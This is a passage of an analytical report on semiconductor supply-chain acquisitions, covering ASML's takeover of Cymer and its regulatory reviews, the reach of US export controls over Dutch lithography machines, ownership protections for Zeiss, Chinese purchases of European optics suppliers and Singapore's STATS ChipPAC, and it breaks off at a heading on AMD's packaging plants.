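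ASML has already run an EUV source at 1,000 watts. Its engineers doubled the number of droplets to about 100,000 a second and shaped each one with two weak pulses instead of one. In *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, van Gerven (2026) writes that source power will no longer limit output, which he expects to eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

### The simpler DUV laser

A DUV source is an excimer laser, which uses a mixture of gases instead of a plasma made from molten metal droplets. The gases do not normally combine, but when the laser adds enough energy, their atoms join into short-lived molecules, which release the extra energy as light. Argon and fluorine produce light at 193 nanometres, and krypton and fluorine at 248. Lenses lose much less of this light on the way to the wafer than mirrors lose of EUV light, so a 90-watt laser is enough for 200 wafers an hour.

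Cymer had about 3,750 light sources installed around the world when ASML made its offer, and Gigaphoton was its only serious rival in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lasers. Nikon and Canon also needed these lasers, so the takeover would make their largest competitor the owner of one of their two main suppliers.

Cymer was ASML's main EUV supplier, but it had competition. Gigaphoton was also working on an EUV source, as was Xtreme Technologies, which belonged to the Japanese lamp maker Ushio.

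### The purchase and its reviews

ASML and Cymer announced the deal on 17 October 2012. ASML offered $20 in cash and 1.1502 of its own shares for each Cymer share, which was 61% above Cymer's average share price over the previous 30 days. *ASML microchips says paying 1.95 bn euros for US Cymer* (2012) reported the total as €1.95 billion, or about $2.55 billion. Engineers from both companies had worked together on the light source for more than a year, and ASML expected a merger to bring the teams closer and make the project easier to manage.

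Intel, TSMC and Samsung had agreed that year to invest in ASML, including €1.38 billion for its research, according to ASML's third-quarter results. NDTV's *Chip gear maker ASML to buy Cymer* reported that these investments had made the purchase possible.

CFIUS approved the purchase on 3 January 2013, 78 days after the announcement, according to MLex's *SEC Filing* (2013), a summary of ASML's disclosure to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In the Silicon Valley Group case, seven months passed between announcement and agreement. This time the Justice Department took longer than CFIUS. It demanded more information on 10 December 2012 and did not clear the merger until April, as ASML (2013) announced on the 5th. Taiwan, Germany and Israel had already given competition approval. Japan approved the merger at the beginning of May and South Korea near the end, and ASML completed the purchase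 on 30 May.

The competition authorities had reason to examine whether ASML might charge Nikon and Canon more for Cymer's lasers, serve them late, or learn about their future machines from their orders. ASML could also have kept Gigaphoton's lasers out of its own machines. ASML had promised from the start to run Cymer's commercial operations as an independent division based in the United States. When Japan cleared the deal, ASML (2013) repeated that Cymer would supply all lithography toolmakers, and work with them on research, under "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory commercial terms". ASML's own customers would remain free to choose another company's light source.

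This promise mattered mainly for DUV, since Canon and Nikon were no longer building machines that needed an EUV source. ASML's announcements gave no end date for the promise and named no authority to enforce it.

ASML's announcements mention no conditions imposed by CFIUS, but there may have been some, because the committee keeps its agreements confidential. A demand as large as the one concerning Tinsley would probably have become public anyway, since Cymer's stockholders still had to vote on the merger in February. CFIUS could have obtained smaller commitments, such as limits on who may see certain technical data, without the public learning of them.

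The speed of the clearance suggests CFIUS saw little risk in the buyer. It had already reviewed an ASML acquisition in 2001, and Cymer made commercial light sources rather than spy-satellite optics.

### American export law and ASML's machines

The light-source work stayed in San Diego. ASML's engineers tested the 1,000-watt source there in 2025, according to heise's *EUV Lithography*, although the drive laser comes from Trumpf in Germany. Parts and technical data sent from San Diego to the Netherlands are therefore subject to US export licensing, as Tinsley's would have been.

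A finished machine shipped from the Netherlands to China is harder to regulate under American law. One way to do so is through the machine's American parts, but for most goods bound for China, US rules apply to a foreign-made product on this basis only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value.

The Trump administration ran into this limit after the Dutch government licensed ASML in 2018 to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. The machine's light source came from San Diego, but the US Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its US content was below the 25% threshold, according to one of the sources for Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (2020).

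The audit also makes it doubtful that ASML ever came near the 55% share of American components it promised in 1999. However, the two percentages measure different things, because the export rule counts only parts that would themselves need a licence.

Cymer's location in the United States gave the US government no legal power to block the sale, so it relied on diplomacy, which kept the machine out of China. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and shortly after the visit the Dutch government decided not to renew it.

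The United States has since extended the reach of its rules. In October 2022 it restricted what American citizens and residents could do to help Chinese plants make advanced chips, wherever their employer was based. A year later it relaxed this restriction for Americans working for companies from closely allied countries. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) also tightened the parts rule, cutting the 25% threshold to zero for one class of DUV machine.

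Under the zero threshold, any controlled American part can bring a machine under US law if the buyer will use the machine to make advanced chips. Machines that the exporting country itself controls are exempt. According to Bits&Chips (2023), the change affected the NXT:1980Di, ASML's least advanced immersion machine, whose sale to China the Dutch rules had not restricted. A Cymer laser could be enough to bring such a machine under US law. Using a Gigaphoton laser instead would not exempt the machine if it still contained other controlled American parts, such as any made at ASML's factory in Wilton.

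The other way for the United States to control exports of a Dutch machine is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The Commerce Department widened this rule in 2020 to stop chipmakers from supplying Huawei and extended it to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Netherlands and Japan were exempt because they had their own export controls. Both had reached an understanding with the Biden administration in January 2023 to help restrict equipment sales to China.

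Some members of Congress want to use these powers against ASML directly. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) recommended applying the direct product rule to allied equipment makers if their governments do not match American restrictions. In a letter, lawmakers proposed banning American components from critical machines bound for China (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*). Such a ban would make San Diego decisive, because ASML can't build an EUV machine without the light sources developed there. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, asked the secretary of state to press the Dutch over more DUV machines that ASML planned to ship to China (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026).

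Dutch officials still decide on most of ASML's exports, and American law has worked mostly as a threat that makes them more willing to agree. Each use of the threat gives ASML a reason to buy fewer American parts. After the October 2022 rules, companies warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American products. The EUV light source would be much harder to replace than a pump or a sensor, because Cymer's engineers have worked on it since the late 1990s. But ASML owns the patents and employs the engineers, so it could move the work to another country over several years.

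### Would a refusal have served the United States better?

Defenders of the approval usually argue that Cymer could not have afforded to finish the EUV source alone. Cymer's chief executive, Bob Akins, came close to saying this when the companies announced the deal. He said that Cymer had been investing heavily for several years and that ASML's resources would bring EUV to market sooner. But he was recommending the sale to Cymer's stockholders, and the company was not failing. ASML expected Cymer's DUV business to remain a growing source of profit. Without approval, Cymer would have stayed in business, but its stockholders might have stopped paying for an EUV source that delivered about a tenth of the power ASML needed.

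The technical record partly supports the defence. Cymer's first EUV sources at customers' sites converted about 0.8% of the laser energy that hit the tin into EUV light. In 2011 and 2012, before ASML owned the company, engineers began testing a better laser design that added a pre-pulse. It converted about 2.5% and reached 50 watts in development systems by 2013, so the solution to the power problem was well under way when the takeover closed.

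The light source improved under ASML, but behind schedule. The first next-generation sources produced just over 40 watts in mid-2014, when ASML had wanted 105. Engineers then raised this to 80 and later 100 watts, and by early 2016 a source with a stronger laser and a conversion efficiency above 5% had run at 210 watts for an hour. Nobody can tell how much of this Cymer would have achieved alone, but the delay despite ASML's money suggests that a poorer Cymer would have taken longer.

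ASML could also have financed Cymer's work without buying the company. ASML's own customers had just paid for its research and taken minority stakes in it. A contract would have been more awkward than a purchase, because the two companies would have had to agree on who paid for each setback, but it would probably have kept the project alive. If it had failed, ASML could have turned to Gigaphoton or Xtreme. Both had Japanese owners, so an American refusal might have led to a Japanese company supplying the world's EUV sources. A refusal would most likely have caused a delay of some years, which would have hurt Intel and the American companies that design chips for TSMC to make.

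Blocking the purchase would also have gained Washington little under export law. An American-owned Cymer would have sold ASML the same light sources for the same Dutch machines, so the 25% audit would most likely have had the same result.

The main drawback of the approval is that it gave ASML control over who can use Cymer's technology. In 2013 no American company was trying to build an EUV machine, so an independent Cymer would have had no American customer for its EUV source. Since then, American start-ups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to compete with ASML. One of them, xLight, is developing a rival light source with US government money. A new machine maker that wanted a proven source would now have to buy it from ASML, relying on a supply promise made in 2013. A new source maker would have to persuade ASML to use its product, but ASML intends to keep its own plasma source,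 according to *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026).

On balance, approving the purchase was probably the better choice. ASML funded the light source when progress was slow, and the deal took away no export power that the United States would otherwise have had. But the benefit to the United States depends on ASML keeping the work in San Diego, and no published condition requires this. CFIUS had obtained commitments about American operations from ASML in 2001. In 2012 ASML was already planning to run Cymer from the United States, so a binding promise to keep developing and building light sources there would have been a small concession.

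## Lithography optics: Zeiss stays German while smaller suppliers are sold to China

ASML was able to buy Cymer, a listed company, because the stockholders accepted a good price. Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, can't be bought this way because it belongs to a foundation that may not sell it. Smaller makers of optical parts had no such protection, and between 2017 and 2024 Chinese buyers took over three of them and part of a fourth. In most of these cases, no government had the power to object at the time.

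### What an EUV mirror has to do

A bare surface reflects almost no EUV light that hits it head-on. Zeiss therefore coats each mirror with 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair reflects a little light, and the reflections add up if they leave the mirror in step. This happens when 2d cos θ = λ, where d is the thickness of a pair, θ is the angle between the light and the perpendicular, and λ is the wavelength. For light that arrives head-on, each pair has to be 6.75 nanometres thick, or a few dozen atoms. Light that arrives at an angle needs slightly thicker pairs, so the coating has to vary in thickness across a curved mirror.

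Small improvements in the coating matter a lot because the light bounces about ten times on its way to the wafer. If each mirror reflected 68% of the light instead of 67%, 16% more light would reach the wafer, the same increase as from making the source 16% more powerful.

The shape of the mirror is even harder to get right. A bump of height h changes the length of the light's path by 2h, because the light travels to the mirror and back. Opticians usually consider an image close to perfect if the typical error of the whole system is below a fourteenth of the wavelength, which is about 1 nanometre for EUV. The part of the machine that projects the pattern has six mirrors. If their errors are independent, each mirror may deviate from its ideal shape by 1 ÷ (2 × √6), or about 0.2 nanometres. That is roughly the width of an atom, and chip production requires even smaller errors.

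Zeiss reaches this accuracy by measuring a mirror, removing material with an ion beam, and measuring again. Measuring is as difficult as polishing because the instrument has to detect errors smaller than an atom on a mirror that bends under its own weight. Zeiss had to develop such instruments itself.

Other companies knew how to polish very good mirrors. Tinsley did so for the American EUV prototype in the 1990s, and Nikon and Canon make their own lithography lenses. But a prototype needs only one set of mirrors, while ASML's 48 EUV machines in 2025 needed nearly 300 for projection alone. Zeiss has supplied ASML's optics since the 1980s and kept investing after Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV. A new competitor would have to spend billions to make a few hundred mirrors a year for a single customer, ASML, which owns part of Zeiss's chip-equipment business.

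### Owners who keep the largest suppliers off the market

The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe set up in 1889, owns all of Carl Zeiss AG and the glassmaker Schott. Its statute forbids it to sell its shares in either company, so a foreign bidder cannot buy them at any price, and no government has to decide whether to allow a takeover.

However, the statute does not stop Carl Zeiss AG from selling parts of its business. Its medical-technology subsidiary and its chip-equipment arm, Carl Zeiss SMT, both have outside shareholders. In November 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion in cash for 24.9% of Zeiss SMT, valuing the company at about €4 billion, and it completed the purchase in June 2017. ASML also promised about €220 million for research and about €540 million for plant and other investment over six years, to develop the optics for its next generation of EUV machines.

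ASML deliberately kept its stake just below 25%, because a shareholder with more than that in a German company can usually block changes to its articles of association. Zeiss raised money for a very expensive project without giving up control, and ASML gained a share of the profits and closer ties to a supplier it could not replace.

Zeiss SMT's protection from a foreign takeover therefore depends more on what its parent wants than on the foundation's statute. If Carl Zeiss AG wanted to sell to a buyer outside the EU, German law would require government approval for a stake of 20% or more of the voting rights. The buyer would also have only one customer for EUV mirrors, ASML.

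The Leibinger family owns Trumpf, which builds the laser that drives the EUV source. The company has no listed shares, so the family alone decides whether to sell. Family ownership is a weaker barrier to a sale than a foundation's statute, because heirs can disagree or need money.

ASML is a listed company with shareholders worldwide, so it needs a different defence. An independent foundation, Stichting Preferente Aandelen ASML, holds an option to buy as many new preference shares as there are ordinary shares outstanding. If it exercised the option, it would pay only the shares' tiny nominal value and hold half the votes, enough to stop a bidder from taking control. Many Dutch companies have such foundations, and they work. In 2013 the foundation of the telephone company KPN used its option against América Móvil of Mexico, which then dropped its bid.

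The defence mainly delays a takeover, because ASML must eventually ask its shareholders whether to cancel the preference shares. The foundation must protect ASML's interests and independence, which may differ from the interests of the Dutch state or of chipmakers elsewhere. It could use its option against an American bidder as easily as against a Chinese one. Since 2023 the Dutch government has also been able to review any bid for ASML under its screening act, but for most of the company's history the foundation was the main obstacle to a takeover.

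### Berliner Glas

In 2020 ASML bought Berliner Glas outright. The family-owned company, one of ASML's smaller optics suppliers, had about 1,600 employees and made, among other things, the tables and clamps that hold wafers flat during exposure. These parts have to be nearly as accurate as the optics, because a wafer that is not flat is partly out of focus.

Family ownership did not prevent a sale, although the buyer was the company's customer, ASML. ASML kept the work it needed and agreed in October 2021 to sell the medical business and SwissOptic to the German company Jenoptik. SwissOptic is a Swiss maker of optical components with a subsidiary in Wuhan, China. The two businesses employed about 500 people, and ASML (2021) listed German antitrust clearance as the remaining approval.

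In January 2022, a fire at ASML's Berlin factory damaged part of the area that made wafer clamps for EUV machines. ASML depended on the factory enough that it had to work out a recovery plan before it could reassure customers about deliveries. Because it owned the factory, it could set priorities there itself instead of negotiating with an outside supplier.

### Anteryon: a Dutch order that came too early

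Anteryon of Eindhoven makes lenses, lasers and optical systems. It was part of Philips until 2006, has about 180 employees and sells to ASML, according to Techzine's *Tech company Anteryon did not have to report Chinese takeover to government*. Neither company has published how much ASML buys or for which machines.

In January 2019 WLOPT, a company from Suzhou, paid €32.25 million for 73% of the Dutch company Anteryon. *Dutch company Anteryon acquired by state-owned investor*, by Datenna, a Dutch firm that investigates Chinese ownership, traces WLOPT to the Suzhou Industrial Park, a local government body. An investment fund set up five months before the purchase owned almost all of WLOPT. The park's investment vehicle held 66% of that fund, and China Wafer, a listed chip-packaging company whose largest shareholder also belonged to the park, held another 33%. Press reports of a €40 to €50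 million price probably refer to the value of the whole company, since €32.25 million for 73% implies about €44 million.

China Wafer's chief executive said at the time that the purchase gave WLOPT "access to key technologies" for small optical parts in phones, cars and security equipment. Anteryon's chief executive, Gert-Jan Bloks, said the Chinese side already had designs and needed Anteryon's production technology to bring them to market. The buyer was open about wanting the know-how, but for consumer products rather than lithography.

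The Dutch screening act applies retroactively only to transactions since 8 September 2020, as the law firm Stek (2022) explains, so the minister of economic affairs could not apply it to the original sale. But on 2 April 2021, China Wafer bought the industrial park's 66% stake. On 15 June 2023, two weeks after the law took effect, the minister ordered Anteryon to report that purchase.

Anteryon went to court in Rotterdam, arguing that the minister had reversed the burden of proof (legal commentary *Eerste uitspraak over Wet veiligheidstoets investeringen fusies en overnames*, 2024). The law lets her demand notification of an acquisition, but she did not yet know whether the 2021 transaction legally counted as one. She wanted Anteryon to file a notification and use it to show that the transaction did not count. Anteryon replied that she had to establish whether it was an acquisition before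 demanding a notification. On 25 April 2024 the judge granted Anteryon's request to halt the order, according to a summary by the law firm Buren (2024).

Anteryon had asked for interim relief, so the judge gave only a provisional view of whether the order was lawful. Newspapers overstated the ruling when they reported that Anteryon had not needed to notify the sale. The judge did not find that Chinese ownership of Anteryon was harmless, and he did not rule out a new order based on better evidence.

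There was good reason to doubt that the 2021 transaction changed who controlled Anteryon. The industrial park was the fund's main investor before the transaction and owned China Wafer's largest shareholder afterward. If the same local government had decisive influence throughout, the transaction changed little except how that government held the shares. But China Wafer's stake in the fund rose from a third to nearly all of it, and a listed company with other investors may behave differently from a government fund. Much of this ownership chain was visible in Chinese records, so the minister could have built at least part of her case before ordering a notification.

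TNW's *Dutch minister fears ‘national security risk’ from Chinese ownership of Anteryon* (2024) reported that the minister, Micky Adriaansens, had told the court that the transaction "may pose a risk to national security". Her spokesman would not say what the risk was, according to the legal news site Advocatie. Bloks answered that Anteryon's technology had no military use and was neither sensitive nor unique.

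Whether the technology is unique matters less in Dutch law than his reply suggests. The law defines sensitive technology by the EU's export control lists, according to the government's explanatory note (*Concept nota van toelichting*, Internetconsultatie.nl), and a product can be on those lists even if ten companies make it. Uniqueness does matter for deciding whether Anteryon is a chokepoint supplier, but nobody has published evidence that ASML would struggle to replace Anteryon.

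Techzine reported that the minister was considering her next steps. Dutch law allows no appeal against such an interim ruling, so she would have had to continue through the ordinary objection procedure or issue a new order with stronger grounds. Even a complete victory would have gained her little, because reversing the 2021 transaction would have returned 66% of the fund to the Suzhou Industrial Park, and she could not undo the 2019 sale.

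### Focuslight's three purchases

Focuslight Technologies of Xi'an began in 2007 as a maker of high-power semiconductor lasers. It learned to shape laser light by buying European companies. In March 2017 it took over LIMO of Dortmund, which makes arrays of tiny lenses. In January 2024 it completed the purchase of SUSS MicroOptics of Neuchâtel, Switzerland, from the German equipment maker SÜSS MicroTec. In September 2024 it bought machines and patents for tiny lenses from ams OSRAM, an Austrian lighting and sensor company.

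LIMO's products include the light homogenizer, a part of every DUV lithography machine. The beam from an excimer laser is brighter in some places than in others. If it went straight to the chip pattern, some lines would receive too much or too little light and come out too wide or too narrow. A homogenizer is a glass plate with rows of microscopic cylindrical lenses on both faces. Each lens spreads a narrow slice of the beam over the whole area to be lit. The slices overlap, so their differences in brightness largely average out.

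Focuslight's homogenizers work only with light that passes through glass, so they matter for DUV, which still prints most of the layers on an advanced chip, but not for EUV. In an EUV machine, a Zeiss mirror made of hundreds of small facets does the same job.

In the draft prospectus for its Shanghai listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, Focuslight states that it is an important supplier of homogenizers to a German "Company A". It describes Company A as a world-class optics company and ASML's core supplier of optical equipment. The description fits Zeiss, although the prospectus withholds the name. LIMO thus supplied ASML's supplier, and the prospectus shows no sign of direct sales to ASML.

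LIMO's agreement with Company A covered both supply and a licence to use certain LIMO patents. The agreement expired on 1 October 2020, and Company A has since bought through ordinary orders. Because it took a patent licence along with the parts, Company A had probably considered making them itself or having someone else make them.

SUSS MicroOptics had a similar customer. 中信建投证券's *关于西安炬光科技股份有限公司2024年报告的信息披露监管问询函回复的核查意见* (2025), a brokerage's review of Focuslight's answers to the Shanghai stock exchange's questions about its accounts, lists an unnamed German optics company that supplies the world's leading makers of chip equipment. The company bought RMB 20.9 million (about €2.7 million) of micro-optics from the Swiss business in 2024, just over a tenth of the business's sales. This customer may also be Zeiss, but its founding year is given as 1996, and Zeiss SMT was founded in 2001.

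Focuslight sells the same kind of part to China's lithography industry. According to its prospectus, its customers include Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main builder of lithography machines, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The prospectus also states that Focuslight's homogenizers are used in the country's main lithography research projects and prototypes. Its current and former shareholders include an institute of the academy and Hubble, an investment company that Huawei controls.

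#### The race to close the Swiss purchase

SÜSS MicroTec announced in February 2023 that it would part with its micro-optics business. Focuslight first bid in July and learned in August that as many as five competitors had also reached the second round. By late September only one other bidder was left. Focuslight and SÜSS signed an agreement in November at an announced price of €75.5 million. Focuslight later reported that it paid about RMB 455 million, or €58 million, for the shares. The rest was probably debt that it took over or repaid.

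According to 中信建投证券, Focuslight knew that Switzerland was drafting a law to restrict foreign investment, saw this as a serious risk to the deal, and wanted to finish before the law could apply. It did not send its valuation firm to the Swiss factory, partly because it feared that requesting another inspection would damage the sellers' trust in a Chinese buyer. The Shaanxi securities regulator later gave the valuers a formal warning, partly for failing to visit.

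When the purchase closed, Focuslight (2024) promised to grow with the existing Swiss facilities and to invest significantly in research and manufacturing there. Within a year it had moved production of optics for car lights from Neuchâtel to Shaoguan in southern China and closed one of the two Swiss plants. The Swiss workforce fell from more than 140 to fewer than 100.

The reasons for the move to Shaoguan were commercial, and any owner might have considered it. The car-optics line had lost money before the takeover, with a gross margin of minus 42% in 2023, and wages and rent were far lower in Shaoguan. The other Swiss plant, which makes optics for industrial customers, including chip-equipment makers, stayed open, and Focuslight planned to spend 3 to 4 million Swiss francs on improving it. But the company also built a plant in Dongguan for the final production steps of its data-centre optics,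 and it will finish most of the orders it has received for these parts there.

#### The ams OSRAM assets

The third purchase had the least to do with chipmaking. In May 2024, Focuslight agreed to pay ams OSRAM a base price of €50 million for 142 patents and equipment in Singapore and Switzerland. The seller's contributions to start-up costs reduced the final price to about €43.7 million. The technology is used to make stacks of miniature lenses for headsets, medical endoscopes and cars. *Focuslight snaps up ams Osram passive optics division* (2024) explains that ams OSRAM was getting rid of businesses outside its core after a merger left it heavily in debt.

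Speed was part of the attraction for Focuslight too. The company noted in a stock-exchange filing, *第三届监事会第二十七次会议决议公告* (2024), that a new mask aligner, the main machine for this work, often takes more than a year to arrive. Focuslight avoided that wait by buying a working production line.

### Which of these sales a government could review

In the same filing, Focuslight reported, based on advice from its foreign lawyers, that the ams OSRAM purchase needed no approval from the investment authorities of Switzerland or Singapore. Their conclusion is credible because Switzerland had no general screening law, and Singapore's, in force since March 2024, covers only companies that the government has named in advance. Austria, the seller's home country, had little to review because the equipment was elsewhere.

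The other sales varied more:

| Sale | Buyer | Power to review at the time |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO, 2017 | Focuslight | Germany could review it, since a non-EU buyer was taking more than 25%, but the parties did not have to file |
| 24.9% of Zeiss SMT, 2017 | ASML | None in Germany, because ASML is an EU company |
| 73% of Anteryon, 2019 | Suzhou fund | None under Dutch law |
| Berliner Glas, 2020 | ASML | None in Germany, because ASML is an EU company |
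| Anteryon's parent fund, 2021 | China Wafer | The Dutch act, if the transaction counted as an acquisition |
| SUSS MicroOptics, 2024 | Focuslight | None in Switzerland |

LIMO is the only one of the Chinese purchases that a government clearly could have stopped at the time. Germany did not publicly intervene. Its rules then did not single out chip equipment, and a Dortmund lens maker would have been easy to overlook. SUSS MicroOptics had a German parent, but German screening covers companies in Germany, so Berlin had no say over the factory in Neuchâtel.

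The Swiss government sent its screening bill to parliament in December 2023, a few weeks before Focuslight closed the SUSS purchase. Parliament passed it two years later, and the act is not expected to take effect before 2027. Even if it had been in force, it would probably not have stopped the purchase, because it is aimed at buyers that a foreign state controls, and Focuslight's controlling shareholder is its founder, Liu Xingsheng. To block the deal, Swiss officials would have had to show that the Chinese state controlled the company indirectly.

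This limit reflects a disagreement between the Swiss government, which had never wanted a screening law, and parliament, which insisted that it draft one. The government argued that Switzerland had benefited from openness to foreign capital and that no past takeover had endangered its security. Restricting the law to state buyers keeps the burden on ordinary investors low. But such a law misses buyers like Focuslight, because a private company can pass technology to a state-backed programme by selling to it.

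### Are these companies chokepoints?

Zeiss SMT is plainly a chokepoint supplier, and so is Trumpf, because ASML has no other qualified source for its drive lasers. The evidence suggests that LIMO and SUSS MicroOptics are not. Focuslight's prospectus lists four main foreign companies in its field: II-VI (now Coherent) of the United States, Trumpf, SÜSS MicroTec and FISBA of Switzerland. It also lists Jenoptik as both a customer and a supplier. Several companies therefore have the basic skills, although not all of them make homogenizers for lithography, and a toolmaker would need time to test a new supplier's parts.

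The customers' behaviour supports this. ASML bought Cymer, Berliner Glas and a quarter of Zeiss SMT to secure things it could not easily get elsewhere. SUSS MicroOptics was openly for sale for most of 2023 at a price ASML or Zeiss could easily have afforded, and neither bought it. The losing bidders' names are not public, so ASML or Zeiss may have bid, but if so, it did not think the business was worth outbidding Focuslight for.

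Focuslight's purchases are reducing the number of independent suppliers. When Focuslight wrote its prospectus, SÜSS MicroTec competed with LIMO. The two businesses now have the same owner, so customers have one fewer alternative supplier. A few small takeovers can turn a part with five makers into a chokepoint, even if none looks important by itself. A government that judges each sale separately is likely to miss this.

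The risk of a Chinese owner cutting off supply seems modest for now. The lithography parts are still made in Dortmund and at the remaining Swiss plant, under European law and by European staff. If Focuslight stopped deliveries, it would lose valuable customers, who would find other suppliers. China's government could still order it to stop, and such an order would do more harm if Focuslight moved this production to China, as it did with the optics for car lights.

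The loss of know-how is the more serious concern, and much of it has already happened. Focuslight itself says its ability to shape light began with the purchase of LIMO. By the end of 2020, it had a technical team for this work in Dongguan as well as Dortmund and was supplying China's lithography prototypes. Nobody outside those projects can say how much this helped. A homogenizer is one part among many thousands, and an accurate projection lens is far harder to make. Chinese institutes might have developed a good enough homogenizer on their own, but Focuslight's purchase of LIMO gave them a domestic supplier whose products had already met the standards of ASML's main optics supplier.

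Fairly light conditions on the sale could have dealt with the supply risk. Switzerland or Germany could have required the buyer to keep serving existing customers for ten years and to keep the lithography work where it was. Know-how is harder to contain. Focuslight merged its Swiss engineers into its own business units and shares its core production processes among its sites, as companies normally do after a takeover. Forbidding this would have removed much of the reason to buy.

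Refusing the Swiss sale would also have done little harm. SUSS MicroOptics was losing money, but it was not about to close, and another bidder had reached the final round. Silicon Valley Group's bankers, by contrast, had found little interest from anyone but ASML in 2000. A refusal might have meant a lower price for the sellers of SUSS MicroOptics, and the car-optics line might have moved to a cheaper country anyway.

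## Chip packaging plants sold to Chinese buyers, 2014 to 2020

Chinese buyers acquired much larger companies in packaging than in optics. Between 2015 and 2020 they bought STATS ChipPAC and UTAC, two contract packagers based in Singapore, and an 85% stake in the plants that packaged AMD's processors. Governments raised few objections because packaging earned thin margins and the owners were glad to sell. AI processors have since made one kind of packaging scarce, so the importance of these sales depends on how much capacity for it the buyers acquired.

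### From cheap finishing work to a bottleneck

In ordinary packaging, a company cuts the finished wafer into chips, fixes each chip to a metal frame or a small circuit board, connects it electrically, seals it in plastic and tests it. Dozens of companies, mostly in low-wage Asian countries, could do this in the 2010s, and they competed on price. When AMD (2015) announced the sale of its plants, it cited a forecast that contract packagers would earn $27.4 billion that year, only 1.1% more than in 2014. AMD expected the sale to cut its capital spending significantly, and it could buy packaging as a service and spend the money on designing processors.

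The better packages of that time used flip-chip. The packager puts solder bumps on the face of the chip and turns it over onto the board, so that connections can cover the whole face instead of only the edges. This is enough for a PC processor, but an AI processor has to fetch enormous amounts of data from memory and often sits idle if the data arrives too slowly. A stack of high-bandwidth memory solves this by sending data over 1,024 wires at once. If each wire carries 8 gigabits (1 gigabyte) a second, one stack delivers 1,024 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200 processor has eight such stacks, and the newest generation of memory doubles the number of wires.

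An ordinary circuit board has no room for thousands of wires between neighbouring chips, so the packager puts an interposer between the chips and the board. The original type is a thin slice of silicon whose wiring is printed by lithography and is much finer than a board's. The packager attaches the processor and memory stacks to a wafer of interposers, seals the gaps, and thins the wafer from below to expose the copper connections running through it. It then cuts the interposers apart and mounts each one on a board. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Some newer versions replace most of the silicon with cheaper organic material and keep small silicon bridges only where two chips meet.

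Mistakes are expensive, because one bad joint can ruin a processor and several memory stacks that all worked before assembly. Customers will therefore pay more for a packager with a good record. Capacity is also hard to add, because interposers are so large. The interposer for a large AI processor measures about 2,700 square millimetres, and fewer than 20 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

Analysts estimated that TSMC could process 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and roughly 75,000 a year later. Most of their projections for the end of 2026 exceeded 100,000. Even with no defects, 75,000 wafers a month would yield fewer than 1.5 million large processors. ASE and Amkor take some of the work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. Hybrid bonding, for which Besi makes the leading machines, packs connections even more closely.

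### JCET buys STATS ChipPAC, 2015

STATS ChipPAC was the world's fourth-largest contract packager, with plants in Singapore, South Korea, Shanghai and Taiwan. Its revenue in 2013 was about $1.6 billion, almost twice that of its buyer, Jiangsu Changjiang Electronics Technology (JCET). It lost $47 million in 2013 and another $25 million in the first nine months of 2014, according to JCET's *Major Asset Purchase Report* (2015).

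A subsidiary of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, held 83.8% of the shares. Thomas reported for Reuters that Temasek was selling large holdings in listed companies to make room for other investments. JCET's offer valued the shares at $780 million, or $1.8 billion including debt, and was 22% below the last traded price. Temasek was willing to accept this discount, which suggests that it expected little from packaging.

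JCET listed advanced packaging technology among its main reasons for buying STATS ChipPAC, which had filed 2,594 patent applications. JCET considered about 300 of the company's patents essential, most of them covering flip-chip and fan-out packaging. In fan-out packaging, the packager embeds chips in a moulded wafer and runs wiring out past their edges, which leaves room for more connections. STATS ChipPAC also brought customers that JCET lacked. It earned 69% of its revenue in the United States and did business with about 11 of the world's 20 largest chip companies.

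JCET could not have paid the $780 million purchase price alone. It planned to contribute $260 million. China's national chip investment fund, which the government had set up three months before JCET announced its offer, would put in $300 million, partly as a loan it could convert into shares. A subsidiary of the chipmaker SMIC would add $100 million, and the Bank of China would lend the rest. JCET thus gained control by contributing a third of the price, although the fund and SMIC's subsidiary could later require it to buy their shares at a price that gave them an agreed return.

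The reviews that JCET's bidding company reported were mostly routine. China's planning agency approved the deal in February and South Korea's competition authority approved it at the end of March, according to JCET-SC's *Update Announcement Relating to the Pre-Conditional Offer Announcement* (2015). The deal was exempt from filing under American antitrust law. JCET-SC's *Voluntary Conditional General Offer Announcement* (2015) confirmed that all remaining approvals had arrived by 26 June, and the takeover took effect in August. JCET's side held 97.36% of the shares when the offer closed, according to a *Form 3* filed with the Singapore exchange (SGX).

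Singapore had no investment screening law in 2015, but its state investment company controlled the target and could have stopped the sale by keeping its shares.

JCET's shareholders did not profit quickly. A year later, Bernstein analyst Mark Li called the merger "an example that China should avoid in the future", according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s semiconductor ambitions get a reality check*.

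Control of JCET has also changed. At the time of the takeover, its controlling shareholder was a company run by its chairman, Wang Xinchao, which held 14% of the shares. According to JCET's June 2024 filing, the national chip fund and SMIC's subsidiary agreed that March to sell a combined 22.5% to a company in the state-owned China Resources group, which would take control. A government examining the buyer in 2015 would have been assessing a private entrepreneur with state backers. Nine years later, the plants in Singapore and South Korea were passing to a state-owned group, and no foreign government needed to approve the original sale again.

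### Tongfu buys most of AMD's plants, 2016

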